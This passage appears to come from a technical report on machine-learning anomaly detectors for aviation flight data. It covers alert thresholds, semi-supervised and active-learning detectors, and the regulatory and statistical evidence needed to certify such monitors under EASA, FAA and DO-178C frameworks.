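The last row of the trial table gives the clearest measurement of how a stricter threshold affects alerts. Each model output a "probability of anomaly" between 0 and 1. The team later calculated that raising the alert threshold from 0.90 to 0.98 would have cut the number of alerts by 61%. Of the 15 case studies in the second trial's report, 14 would still have triggered an alert.

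The share of real faults that the stricter threshold would have kept could differ from 93%. The team chose the cases as examples, so they were probably clearer than average. Four of them had no known cause, and one was an alert that the team classed as false or premature but that the stricter threshold would still have kept. The case it would have lost involved an oil cooler whose vibration rose after maintenance and returned to normal when engineers replaced the fan.

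Another option is to fix the number of reviews instead of the threshold. The airline ranks its flights by score, and analysts work down the list until their time runs out. To see the effect, suppose that the scores of normal and anomalous flights follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to match the first detector's recall and false alarm rate. For the same 100,000 flights, the results are:

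| Flights reviewed | Anomalies found (of 100) | Precision | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,980 (all alarms) | 53 | 1.3% | 330 hours |
| 500 (highest scores) | 22 | 4.5% | 42 hours |
| 100 (highest scores) | 10 | 10% | 8 hours |

Ranking makes each hour of review more productive, but the shorter lists leave out most of the anomalies. The actual number missed depends on how the scores are distributed. If storms and broken sensors produce the highest scores, the top of the list could be less useful than the middle.

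GE Aviation ranked alerts from the helicopter data by how rare their pattern was across gearboxes as well as by how extreme it was. Sensor faults often produce very abnormal data, but the same patterns recur on many aircraft, whereas a cracked gear is rare. The cracked Super Puma gear ranked high. The demonstration used only past data, so it doesn't show how much work the ranking would save. For flight data, the method would also lower the priority of a hazard that had become common across a fleet, such as flying approaches too fast.

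### Showing which channels are responsible

Explanations can help an analyst dismiss a false alarm quickly, though they don't reduce the number of alarms. A VAE's channel errors separated late flaps from rough air in the earlier example. They can also point to a faulty sensor if only one of several airspeed readings has a high error.

The second helicopter trial used a similar aid called influence factors. For each alert, the software calculated how much each vibration indicator contributed to the abnormal score and scaled the contributions so that they added up to 1 at the alert threshold. This let engineers compare indicators with very different units. For the cracked gear, the factors showed that several indicators were responding, which was hard to see in the raw plots.

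The standard factors did not point to any indicator in the alert classed as false or premature, and no single indicator looked abnormal. A second version of the factors, which tracked correlations, eventually revealed an unusual relationship between two indicators. A VAE's channel errors could be just as hard to interpret when only the combination of channels is abnormal.

The project report describes the new outputs as very useful, but the trial did not measure how much time they saved. GE Aviation's analysts also screened the alerts and sent Bristow daily reports on the ones to follow up. This reduced Bristow's workload, partly because GE's analysts did some of the work instead.

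### Learning from experts' verdicts

Experts' verdicts can teach a detector to separate unusual flights from significant ones. The NASA group published a network of this kind, RESAD (Robust and Explainable Semi-supervised Anomaly Detection), in the journal *Aerospace* in 2022. As Memarzadeh and colleagues explain, it adds a classifier to an autoencoder and trains on a few labelled flights together with many unlabelled ones. The training objective has three weighted parts:

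$$w_c \times \text{classification} + w_e \times \text{clustering} + w_r \times \text{reconstruction}$$

The first part rewards correct predictions on the labelled flights. The second pulls flights of the same class together in the latent space and pushes different classes apart, spreading the labels to similar unlabelled flights. The third rewards accurate reconstruction of all the flights.

In tests on NASA's landing data with between 100 and 1,000 labelled windows, RESAD was much more accurate than a network that learned from the labelled windows alone. The reconstruction part made little difference to accuracy, but it helped the network withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to the data. RESAD uses the classifier's output as the alarm score instead of the reconstruction error.

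RESAD also reduced the number of doubtful cases. Flights that were hard to classify fell in a central cluster, which held about 570 of the 6,105 test windows, compared with about 1,350 in a simpler version without the decoder. Experts reviewing only the uncertain flights would therefore have less than half as many to check.

SALAD, the framework in *Novel Active Learning Framework for Anomaly Detection in Aviation*, uses the detector to choose which flights experts should label. It trains a network on the available labels, picks a fixed number of unlabelled flights for review, adds the experts' labels and trains again. It uses the simpler network, which has no decoder, so it doesn't calculate a reconstruction error.

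Memarzadeh and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which flights to label. One chose flights at random. Another, called BALD, favoured flights on which slightly different versions of the classifier confidently disagreed. A third chose flights from the uncertain central cluster at first, then gradually widened the selection to all the clusters. This third method started with 40 labels, added 40 per round, and reached an average accuracy of 75% with 200 labels and more than 85% with 600. At a dozen labels an hour, 600 labels take about 50 hours.

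These accuracies are of little use for estimating false alarms in service. If a detector classified 85% of normal flights correctly, it would flag the other 15%, almost four times as many as the first CVAE. SALAD's false alarm rate may well be lower, because accuracy differed between classes, but it can't be calculated from the average. A program also simulated the experts by looking up existing labels, so the test left out the hesitation and disagreement of real reviews.

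### What the labels leave out

A detector trained on labelled flights becomes good at recognising the kinds of problems that were labelled, but it may classify a new kind of hazard as normal or as a known problem. If experts mark many rough-air flights as harmless, the detector may also miss a real problem that occurs in rough air. Training on labels could therefore reduce an airline's false alarms but make the monitor less likely to detect the unknown hazards the airline wanted it to find.

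The SALAD experiment tested this risk by starting with five nominal windows and five with speed anomalies, but no labels for path anomalies or late flaps. Each round sent ten more windows for review. BALD and the clustering method classified at least 60% of each anomaly type correctly after 130 to 180 labels were added. To reach the same level, random selection needed 210 labels for speed anomalies, 420 for path anomalies and 460 for late flaps.

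BALD needed the fewest labels to learn the two hidden types well. It reached 90% accuracy on late flaps after 200 labels and 75% on path anomalies after 300, while the clustering method needed 410 and 590. But BALD never reached 75% on speed anomalies, which resemble normal flights more closely. The clustering method reached that level after 310 labels.

Reviewing uncertain flights can therefore uncover a type of anomaly that had no label, but the test made this fairly easy. The two hidden types made up 10.4% of the data, so even a random batch of ten flights would contain about one. If a new hazard affected 1 flight in 1,000, a random selection of 800 flights, the number reviewed in the experiment, would contain only 0.8 of them on average. Selecting uncertain flights would improve the odds only if the detector was unsure about the new hazard. If it confidently classified those flights as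 normal, experts would not review them.

An airline can limit this loss by reserving some of its reviews for flights chosen without the labels. In the bell-curve example, analysts who used 100 of their 500 reviews on the flights with the highest reconstruction errors would find about ten anomalies, possibly including some of a new kind. Reviewing a further 50 flights chosen at random would help reveal common problems that both methods missed, but there would be only a 5% chance that these included one of the 1 in 1,000 flights that are anomalous.

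## Which aviation standards would apply to such a monitor?

An airline could add a VAE to its flight data analysis today without having the software certified. If the VAE replaced a maintenance inspection, an aviation authority would have to approve the change. If it warned pilots in flight, its manufacturer would have to meet the safety rules for aircraft systems. Those rules are designed for software that engineers can trace to written requirements, and a trained network is hard to trace this way. European and US authorities were still developing an approach for learned models in autumn 2026.

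### Analysis after landing

The EU's air operations regulation requires airlines to run an FDM programme for aeroplanes over 27 tonnes. Airlines must not use the programme to punish crews, and they must protect the sources of the data. The accompanying guidance describes exceedance detection, routine measurements from all flights and statistical analysis, but it doesn't prescribe an algorithm. In the United States, an airline that wants legal protection for its FOQA data must get FAA approval for its plan to collect and analyse the data, but this approval doesn't cover the program's code.

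Neither system applies the standards for airborne software to a program in an airline's safety office, but such a program may eventually need some form of approval. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposes a test for whether AI tools used by airlines and other approved organisations need qualification, which means formal evidence that a tool is fit for a particular task. A tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently check its output. If a safety-related activity relies on unchecked output, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

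A VAE could fall on either side of this line, depending on how the airline uses it. If the airline keeps its exceedance rules and uses the VAE only to add flights to the review list, analysts check every alarm, and an anomaly that the VAE misses leaves the airline no worse off than before. If the airline instead drops the rules and reviews only the flights that the VAE flags, it relies on the VAE's unchecked classification of the rest as normal. With the 2023 Gaussian VAE and the earlier example of 100,000 flights, nobody would look at about 98,500 of them, including 22 of the 100 anomalous ones.

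EASA's test is not yet a rule. But *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA's AI rulemaking plan, lists the air operations regulation among those the agency intends to amend, so requirements for flight data monitoring software could follow.

### Replacing a maintenance inspection

A VAE used to detect developing faults needs little approval if engineers still carry out every scheduled inspection, because an alarm only leads to an extra check. It needs more approval if an airline wants to skip or postpone an inspection because the monitor has raised no alarm.

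Helicopter regulators call this an airworthiness credit. The FAA's guidance on helicopter health monitoring covers everything from the sensor to the ground computer and the maintenance decision. The applicant first works out the worst effect of a wrong result, such as a missed crack in a gear. More serious effects require stronger evidence. Direct evidence can come from service experience or tests on parts with deliberately introduced faults.

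Manufacturers, airlines and authorities use a method called MSG-3 to work out an airliner's initial inspection schedule. Recent editions let them consider health monitoring as an alternative to some scheduled tasks. The authority still has to approve the resulting maintenance programme.

Whether a monitor is a good substitute for inspections depends partly on how much warning a fault gives. If engineers inspect a part every 500 flying hours and a crack becomes detectable 40 hours before the part fails, an inspection would fall within those 40 hours for only 8% of such cracks. A monitor that checked every flight could do better even if it missed some. If cracks were instead detectable for 5,000 hours before failure, ten inspections would have a chance of finding each one. A monitor that missed a crack on one flight might miss it on every other flight, so replacing the inspections could make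 the aircraft less safe.

### Air traffic equipment

NASA's live radar monitor reported unusual landings only after they had happened. A version that alerted controllers during the approach would become part of the air traffic system, for which the EU has three approval routes:

- Equipment that helps controllers separate aircraft, prevent collisions or communicate with pilots needs a certificate from EASA.
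- For ground equipment that sends or receives signals for communication, navigation or surveillance, an approved design organisation declares that the design complies.
- Most other air traffic equipment needs a statement of compliance, which the air traffic service provider can issue.

EASA's July 2026 consultation list includes proposed updates to the specifications for all three. A VAE that warned controllers of a possible collision would probably need a certificate. The provider would also have to assess the safety of the change before using the VAE. The usual software standard is ED-109A (DO-278A in the United States), the ground-based counterpart of the airborne standard described below.

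### On-board systems

Before a company can put a monitor on an airliner, EASA or the FAA must approve it as part of the aircraft's design or as a change to that design. The main safety rule is numbered 25.1309 in both the European and US codes. Under this rule, the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely the failure must be.

Two industry guidelines from 2023 describe how to show this. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft systems, and ARP4761A covers the safety assessment. Engineers first list the ways each function could fail, called failure conditions, and classify each one by its effect on the aircraft, crew and passengers. They then divide the resulting safety requirements among the parts of the system and check that the finished system meets them.

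The severity also determines how rigorously the company must develop the software. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has five levels:

| Severity | Typical effect | Maximum average probability per flight hour | Software level | DO-178C objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | None | E | 0 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |
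| Major | Significantly more work or smaller safety margins | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margins, or serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |

No single failure may cause a catastrophic condition, however unlikely that failure is. ARP4754B sometimes allows a lower software level if an independent system protects against the same failure.

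The probabilities mainly describe equipment failures, such as a broken sensor. Engineers normally don't estimate the probability of a software error. Instead, they follow the development process for the required level and treat that as sufficient protection.

### Two failure conditions in one monitor

If a VAE monitor warns pilots about dangerous approaches, its safety assessment has to consider at least two failure conditions: a warning during a safe approach and no warning during a dangerous one.

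A false warning could make the crew abandon a safe landing, which adds work close to the ground. If the assessment classifies this as major, the limit is 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, or one false warning in 50,000 flights. The Gaussian VAE falsely flagged 1.4% of normal take-offs. The same rate on landings would be 700 times the limit for a major condition and 7 times the limit for a minor one.

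A missed anomaly matters only when the approach is dangerous. Suppose 1 flight in 1,000 has a dangerous approach. The Gaussian VAE missed 22% of anomalies, so a dangerous approach would go without a warning about once in 9,000 flight hours. If the assessment classified every such case as hazardous, this rate would be 1,100 times the limit of once in 10 million flight hours. But pilots and existing warning systems would catch most of these approaches. If they caught 999 in 1,000, the remaining rate would be about once in 9 million flight hours, close to the limit.

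That calculation assumes that the VAE and the other protections fail independently. A faulty airspeed sensor could give both the pilots and the VAE wrong data, and ARP4761A includes methods for finding such common causes. The classification also depends on how crews use the monitor. If the aircraft is already safe enough without it, a missed anomaly might count as minor. That is harder to justify if pilots rely on the monitor and check less carefully themselves.

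The monitor has to meet both requirements at the same alarm threshold, so the company can't solve one problem by ignoring the other.

The word "failure" also doesn't fit every unwanted alert. Guidance on cockpit alerts distinguishes a false alert, which results from a fault in the alerting system, from a nuisance alert, which a working system gives when the crew doesn't need it. A VAE alarm in harmless rough air is a nuisance alert, since nothing has broken. The rule on crew alerts, 25.1322, requires designers to minimise the effects of both kinds, so the safety assessment for a VAE has to include errors that occur while every component works as designed. Neither a hardware failure rate nor a software level describes such errors well.

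### Why learned weights don't fit DO-178C

Under DO-178C, engineers break high-level requirements down into detailed ones and write code to implement them. They trace each requirement to the code and back, then test whether the code meets the requirements. At the more critical levels, they also measure whether the tests have exercised the code's structure. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can independently change the outcome.

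An exceedance check fits this process easily. The requirement might be to warn the crew if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet and more than 20 knots above its reference speed. The code needs two comparisons, and engineers can test values just above and below each limit.

A VAE's output depends on all its weights together, so no particular weight implements a requirement such as "detect late flaps". A single fully connected layer between 3,040 input numbers and 256 latent variables would have 778,240 weights. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and one ordinary flight could exercise nearly all of it. Testers could therefore cover all the code and still learn very little about which anomalies the network detects.

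Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025), in *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, contrast functions inferred from data with functions hard-coded from requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also describes DO-178C as insufficient for AI. DO-178C can still apply to the code that runs the network, but it does not cover the data and training, which determine most of the network's behaviour.

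The gap is wider for a network trained without labels, such as a VAE, because its training data doesn't give the desired answer for each example, as it would in supervised learning. Someone therefore still has to show that poor reconstruction is a useful sign of danger.

### Learning assurance

EASA's proposed solution is learning assurance, a set of planned activities that cover the data and the training as well as the code. In the second issue of its Concept Paper on AI, EASA sets out objectives for each stage, which amount to the following process:

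1. The applicant writes requirements for the model and defines its operational design domain (ODD), the range of conditions in which it is designed to work. For a landing monitor, the ODD might specify aircraft types, airports and wind speeds.
2. The applicant collects and prepares the data, checks that they are accurate and represent the whole ODD, and keeps separate sets for training, validation and testing.
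3. The applicant chooses the network design, training objective, settings and performance measures, and documents the choices.
4. After training, the applicant tests the model on unseen data. This stage also covers generalisation (how well performance carries over to new data), the stability of the training, and robustness to unusual or slightly altered inputs.
5. Engineers convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and check that the conversion has preserved its performance.
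6. They verify the integrated system against its requirements, and people independent of the developers check the work on data and learning.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with specification on the way down and testing on the way up. EASA draws its process as a W because data and training need their own cycle of specification and testing inside the conventional one.

Besides learning assurance, EASA expects an analysis of the system's intended use, safety, security and ethics, and it sets objectives for how people work with the system. If some uncertainty about the model remains, the applicant may need to reduce the risk in another way, for example with a conventional backup.

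The objectives depend on the safety risk and how much authority the system has. Level 0 covers automated analysis with no link to decision-making. At Level 1, AI supports a person's analysis or decisions. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 people have little or no real-time involvement. A VAE that ranks flights for an analyst or warns a pilot would be at Level 1, while one that started a go-around under the pilot's supervision would be at Level 2.

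The framework also creates a use for anomaly detectors, because EASA expects an AI system's inputs to be monitored in operation to check that they stay within the ODD. If a VAE did this for a runway-finding network, the aircraft's safety would partly depend on the VAE, so the applicant would need evidence for both networks.

An objective such as "represent the whole ODD" doesn't specify how much data an applicant needs. EASA therefore managed a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to identify practical methods. EASA reports that a consortium of Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis carried it out. The project covered generalisation, the completeness and representativeness of data, and robustness.

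### The machine-learning rules in late 2026

None of the main documents on machine learning is binding:

| Document | Latest known status | Models trained without labels |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Guidance, published March 2024 | Covered |
| EASA's proposed specifications, NPA 2025-07 | Consultation closed in March 2026, responses to comments still due in September | Covered |
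| EASA Concept Paper, proposed Issue 3 | Consultation closed in August 2026 | Covered |
| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Strategy, published in 2024 | No detailed objectives for them |
| Industry standard ED-324/ARP6983 | Draft in late October 2026 | Probably outside the first edition |

NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment from November 2025, is the closest to a regulation. It turns the ideas in Issue 2 into detailed specifications and sets out methods that EASA would accept as evidence of compliance. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, it covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2. A VAE monitor would therefore fall within its scope.

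Adopting these specifications would not by itself make them apply to a particular monitor. EASA plans a second proposal to connect them to the rules for each area of aviation, such as aircraft design, maintenance and air traffic control. It had planned to publish this proposal in 2026, but in September *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described it as still to come.

EASA (2026) says Issue 3 of the Concept Paper goes beyond the first proposal to explore reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic. It also covers Level 3. These additions matter little for a VAE that only raises alarms.

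The FAA's 2024 roadmap distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in use. A VAE with fixed weights belongs to the first group, which is easier to assess because its behaviour doesn't change after approval. If an airline retrained it every month, each new version could need a fresh assessment. The FAA favours a gradual approach that starts with lower-risk uses, but the roadmap gives no approved method for showing that a learned model is safe.

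More recent US work includes *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 research project. It evaluates methods for verifying learned systems but does not set policy. For now, a manufacturer would have to agree with the FAA on the evidence for each project. Warwick notes in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation* that Europe and the United States struggle to harmonise their rules because their rulemaking processes differ so much.

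A shared industry standard could reduce this problem. EUROCAE, a European body that develops aviation standards, and its US-based counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write one, designated ED-324/ARP6983. EUROCAE (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment.

The standard has taken longer than planned. The committee opened a draft for comment in August 2025, when slides by SAE International & EUROCAE (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026, the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Supporting reports, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

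Publication would not make ED-324 compulsory, because regulators would first have to recognise it as an acceptable way to meet their rules, as they did with DO-178C. The first edition of ED-324 is likely to concentrate on supervised models trained before they enter service. A VAE developer could probably reuse its steps for data management and implementation, but would have to agree separately with the regulator on how to specify and test a model that learned without labels.

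### Where the EU AI Act comes in

The EU AI Act affects aircraft systems mostly through aviation law. Under the Act as amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), only a few articles apply directly to high-risk AI in aviation products. Instead, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components. The July 2026 amendment extended this duty to seven more articles of the main aviation regulation, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. EASA and the national aviation authorities remain responsible for approval and enforcement.

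The amendment also changed the definition of a safety component, which now covers components intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and components whose failure would endanger them. A VAE that warns pilots about dangerous approaches would fit, but a program in an airline's office probably would not, because it isn't part of an aircraft.

An office program could still come under the Act if an airline used its anomaly scores to judge individual pilots, because the Act separately treats AI for monitoring and evaluating workers as high-risk. The airline might then have to meet the obligations for such systems, which apply from 2 December 2027. It could also breach the FDM rules against using the data to punish crews.

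## What evidence would show that such a monitor is safe enough?

If a false warning counts as only a minor failure, a few thousand flight hours could show whether a VAE raises false alarms rarely enough to be used for advising pilots. The Gaussian VAE that NASA tested in 2023 would fail this test because it raises too many. If an error could be hazardous, one large airline would need decades of flights to show whether such errors are rare enough. In either case, real anomalies are so rare that the evidence on missed anomalies will be weaker than the evidence on false alarms.

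If a VAE warned an airliner's crew of an unstable approach, for example, its manufacturer would probably present the evidence for its safety as an assurance case. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) defines an assurance case as a structured, auditable set of arguments, supported by evidence, that a system meets requirements such as safety.

The VAE is worth adding only if it catches approaches that warnings based on fixed rules miss. Some aircraft already have such warnings. The *Mark V and Mark VII EGPWS Pilot's Guide* (2011) describes a Honeywell system that calls out "Flaps", "Too fast" or "Too high", then "Unstable" if the problem remains at about 450 feet. A business jet manual, *Model 560XL*, describes a similar system that also checks the landing gear, sideways deviation and descent rate.

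### What must the monitor detect?

A requirement to "detect unforeseen hazards" is impossible to test, because nobody can list the hazards. The manufacturer could instead require the monitor to flag statistically rare approaches, which is testable, but a rare approach may be safe. The manufacturer could also require the monitor to flag whatever a panel of training captains judges unsafe. This is closer to the real goal, but the captains would have to review every test flight and would sometimes disagree.

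The most practical option is to name the types of anomaly, set a minimum recall for each, and limit false warnings. For example, the monitor might have to catch 90% of late flaps and 90% of large speed deviations before the aircraft descends through 500 feet, with false warnings on at most 1 flight in 500, which is the limit for a minor failure on two-hour flights. The weakness of this option is that rules can already detect most anomalies that experts can name.

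The manufacturer can get some evidence about unforeseen anomalies by hiding several known types from everyone who designs and tunes the monitor. If it hides eight types and the monitor detects them all, the result shows with 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 69% of unforeseen types, but only if the eight are a random sample of those types, which they can't be because they are already known. The assurance case should therefore treat the detection of unforeseen hazards as a possible benefit and not rely on it.

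How early the monitor can warn matters as much as its recall. The windows in NASA's landing data end shortly after the aircraft passes 500 feet, about 40 seconds before touchdown at a typical descent rate. The existing rules can trigger a warning from 1,000 feet, about 40 seconds earlier. A cockpit version would need windows that end sooner, and results from NASA's windows might not hold for those.

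### From a safety target to a network requirement

The closest published example is a system that warns pilots if they taxi towards a "no entry" sign, described in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025). It uses a neural network to detect the sign in camera images. Pilots are still responsible for seeing the sign themselves, so the safety assessment classes a failed alert as minor, with a probability limit of 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

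The assessment gives missed signs a share of that limit, 4 in 10,000 flights. An aircraft passes two signs on an average flight, so the limit for each sign is 2 in 10,000. The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six. If misses in different images are independent, a network that misses the sign in 10% of images fails to confirm it about 5 times in 100,000, well within that sign's limit.

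But the images are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. Glare that hides the sign in one image will probably hide it in the next. In the worst case, the network misses the sign either in all 12 images or in none, and the system fails 10% of the time, about 2,000 times the calculated rate. Pai therefore uses the independence assumption only to set the requirements, and says that engineers must verify them on realistic, correlated data.

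The same problem would affect a VAE that scores several windows during one approach. If it reconstructs a dangerous descent well in one window, it will probably do so in the next. The manufacturer should therefore count each approach, rather than each window, as one test case.

Pai's method also covers only missed signs so far, so an approach monitor would need a second set of requirements for false warnings.

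### Do the data cover the operating conditions?

EASA expects the test data to cover the whole operational design domain (ODD). Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) show in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* how hard this is even for a simple system. They divided the conditions for a collision avoidance system into 192,000 combinations of relative altitude, climb rate and time to closest approach. Their existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 3.4% of the combinations.

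The team then removed combinations that could not lead to a collision, such as aircraft too far apart in altitude to meet in the time left. That left 76,416 combinations, of which the data covered 2.6%. The low figure is expected, because the team had not designed the original simulations for coverage. The method's main benefit is a list of the missing combinations, which engineers can test next.

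For the approach monitor, suppose the ODD includes 30 runways, three aircraft variants, five bands of headwind, five of crosswind, four of weight, two landing flap settings and three levels of turbulence. That makes 54,000 combinations. If each of 150,000 recorded approaches were equally likely to fall in any combination, about 3,400 combinations would still have no approaches. Real flights cluster in common conditions, so the number of empty combinations would be much higher.

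Stefani and colleagues count a combination as covered if it contains a single data point, whether or not the system worked there. They also note that covering the inputs doesn't guarantee uniform coverage of the network's internal representation. Both limits matter for a VAE, which may poorly reconstruct approaches in strong crosswinds even if the training data include a few.

Most learned systems can switch off when their inputs leave the ODD, but an anomaly monitor has to judge unusual inputs. The manufacturer therefore has to separate the conditions of the flight, such as wind and runway, from the way the aircraft is flying. For example, the monitor should show that it is unavailable in a 50-knot crosswind if that is outside the ODD, but it should give a warning if the aircraft's speed is off by 50 knots in ordinary wind.

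*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* suggests recording the range and expected distribution of each parameter in the operational design domain (ODD), along with the sensor that measures it. A separate program can then check whether the monitor is still operating in the conditions it was tested for. Some conditions, such as turbulence, may have no sensor of their own, so the program would have to infer them from the same recordings that the VAE scores.

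No standard tool can prove that the data are complete. In EASA's *MLEAP Final report* (2024), the research consortium tested methods on speech recognition, aircraft damage inspection and drone collision avoidance. None of the methods measured completeness or representativeness directly, and experts had to interpret the results. The consortium's recommended development process is for supervised models, so a VAE developer would have to adapt it.

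### Are the "normal" flights normal?

The assurance case also has to show that the training data contain few anomalies. Rules can remove known types of anomaly, but finding the others requires a review. If experts check 300 randomly chosen training flights and find no anomalies, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the training flights are anomalous. This limit is too high, because in the earlier example with $\beta = 1$, a network learned to rebuild 73% of a late-flap deviation that occurred in only 1 training flight in 1,000.

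To show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 training flights are anomalous, reviewers would have to check 30,000 flights and find no anomalies. At a dozen flights an hour, that would take 2,500 hours. A higher $\beta$ makes the network less sensitive to anomalous flights in the training data, so choosing a suitable $\beta$ may be more practical than proving the data are this clean.

The monitor can also raise false alarms during rare but legitimate manoeuvres, such as a landing with one engine shut down, when a false warning would be especially unwelcome. The manufacturer could add more examples of these landings to the training data, but the VAE might then also reconstruct similar engine and rudder settings accurately on flights where they are a sign of trouble, and so fail to flag them. EASA's project found that developers have to over-represent rare cases for a model to learn them, which makes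 the data less representative. The manufacturer could instead switch the VAE off during such landings and rely on the existing rules.

The test flights must be separate from the training flights. Putting windows from the same landing approach in both sets would make the test too easy. Holding back all flights from some aircraft, airports and months is better. If engineers change the network after seeing the test results, they need new test flights, because they may have fitted the network to the old ones.

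### How many flights and anomalies does a test need?

If each trial has a probability $p$ of failure, the probability of no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. To show at 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, this probability must be no more than 5%:

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The table applies this "rule of three" to an airline that makes 500 two-hour flights a day, assuming that 1 flight in 1,000 has a real anomaly.

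| What the test must show | Failure-free test | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| False warnings below 1 in 1,000 flight hours (minor) | 3,000 hours | 3 days |
| Below 1 in 100,000 hours (major) | 300,000 hours | 300 days |
| Below 1 in 10 million hours (hazardous) | 30 million hours | 82 years |
| Below 1 in 1 billion hours (catastrophic) | 3 billion hours | 8,200 years |
| Fewer than 10% of anomalies missed | 30 anomalies | 60 days |
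| Fewer than 1% of anomalies missed | 300 anomalies | 600 days |

Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, put the world's commercial traffic at roughly 40 million flights a year. If each flight lasted two hours, it would take about 38 years to accumulate 3 billion flight hours.

The airline could run the false-warning tests in "shadow mode", in which the monitor records its warnings but doesn't show them to the crew. The three-day test for a minor failure covers 1,500 flights. With its false-warning rate of 1.4% at take-off, the Gaussian VAE would raise about 21 false warnings on those flights. Three days would cover little of the year's weather, so a useful trial would have to last longer.

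The tests for missed anomalies are harder than they look in the table. Someone has to find the anomalies without using the monitor, and reviewing 300,000 flights at a dozen an hour would take 25,000 hours. Each type of anomaly with its own 1% limit also requires its own 300 anomalies. The Gaussian VAE caught 78% of anomalies, so it has less than a 1% chance of catching even 20 in a row.

A good monitor can also fail the test by chance. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of catching all 300 anomalies. Allowing one miss raises the number of anomalies needed to about 470. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends using a power analysis to choose a test size that gives a good system a reasonable chance of passing and a bad one a small chance.

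Dependence between flights further increases the number of test flights needed. Suppose the flights come in groups of ten that landed on the same runway in the same weather, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.2. A standard correction divides the number of flights by $1 + 9 \times 0.2 = 2.8$, so the 150,000 flights in the test for a major failure provide only as much evidence as about 54,000 independent ones.

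Other statistical methods don't remove the difficulty. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) suggests using Hoeffding's inequality to calculate how many samples would show a failure rate below 1 in 1 billion at 99% confidence. The inequality works for any failure rate but is very inefficient for rare failures. It requires about 2.3 billion billion samples, compared with 4.6 billion for a failure-free test. It is more useful for moderate error rates. Pai, for example, used it to show that 26,393 independent images would be enough to estimate the network's error to within 1.2 percentage points.

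Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the testing required by counting earlier evidence of reliability. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) describes it as the preferred method for high-reliability claims, because it avoids optimistic assumptions about that evidence. For conventional software, the evidence might come from a long record of similar products, but a flight VAE has no such record.

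Mathematical limits on how much worse a network performs on new data than on its training data could also help. In EASA's project, these limits gave precise results for moderately sized networks but were inconclusive for deep ones.

### Can simulated anomalies fill the gap?

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* recommends adding simulated tests because labelled real data take a long time to collect. The simplest method is to alter real recordings, for example by moving the flap extension 15 seconds later. But flaps add drag and change the aircraft's pitch, so a real delay would also change other channels. If engineers shift only the flap channel, the VAE may detect a mismatch between channels that would never occur in flight. The test would then overestimate the VAE's recall.

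A flight simulator keeps the channels consistent with one another but may leave out sensor noise and the small corrections that pilots make. The manufacturer can check for this by running simulated normal approaches through the VAE and comparing their scores with those of real normal approaches. If the scores differ, the scores of simulated anomalies are not reliable.

The evidence also needs to include some real anomalies, for comparison with the simulated ones. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of simulated late flaps but only 45 of 50 real cases. From the real cases, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it misses fewer than about 20% of real late flaps, and thousands more simulations wouldn't lower that limit. Good results on simulated anomalies may not carry over to real ones. The DAE detector, for example, did far better on invented crashes than on a real diversion.

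Simulation is better suited to finding weaknesses. Engineers can vary the timing, speed and wind until the monitor misses something, then correct the problem. As *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) explains, finding one late terrain warning shows only that failure is possible. Nor can engineers conclude that the failure rate is low because a search found no such case. To estimate the rate, they have to sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur in service.

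### Sensor faults and unclear warnings

The manufacturer should test how the monitor responds to noise, missing samples, delayed channels and stuck sensors. Small errors in the data should not change the result, but the monitor must still detect small deviations that matter.

Formal methods can sometimes prove that no error below a given size would change the result for one recorded approach. EASA's project found that most such proofs are local, meaning they cover only a small region around a particular input. A proof for one approach to Denver does not cover an approach in different wind. Proofs for many recorded approaches would be useful evidence but would still leave most possible approaches uncovered.

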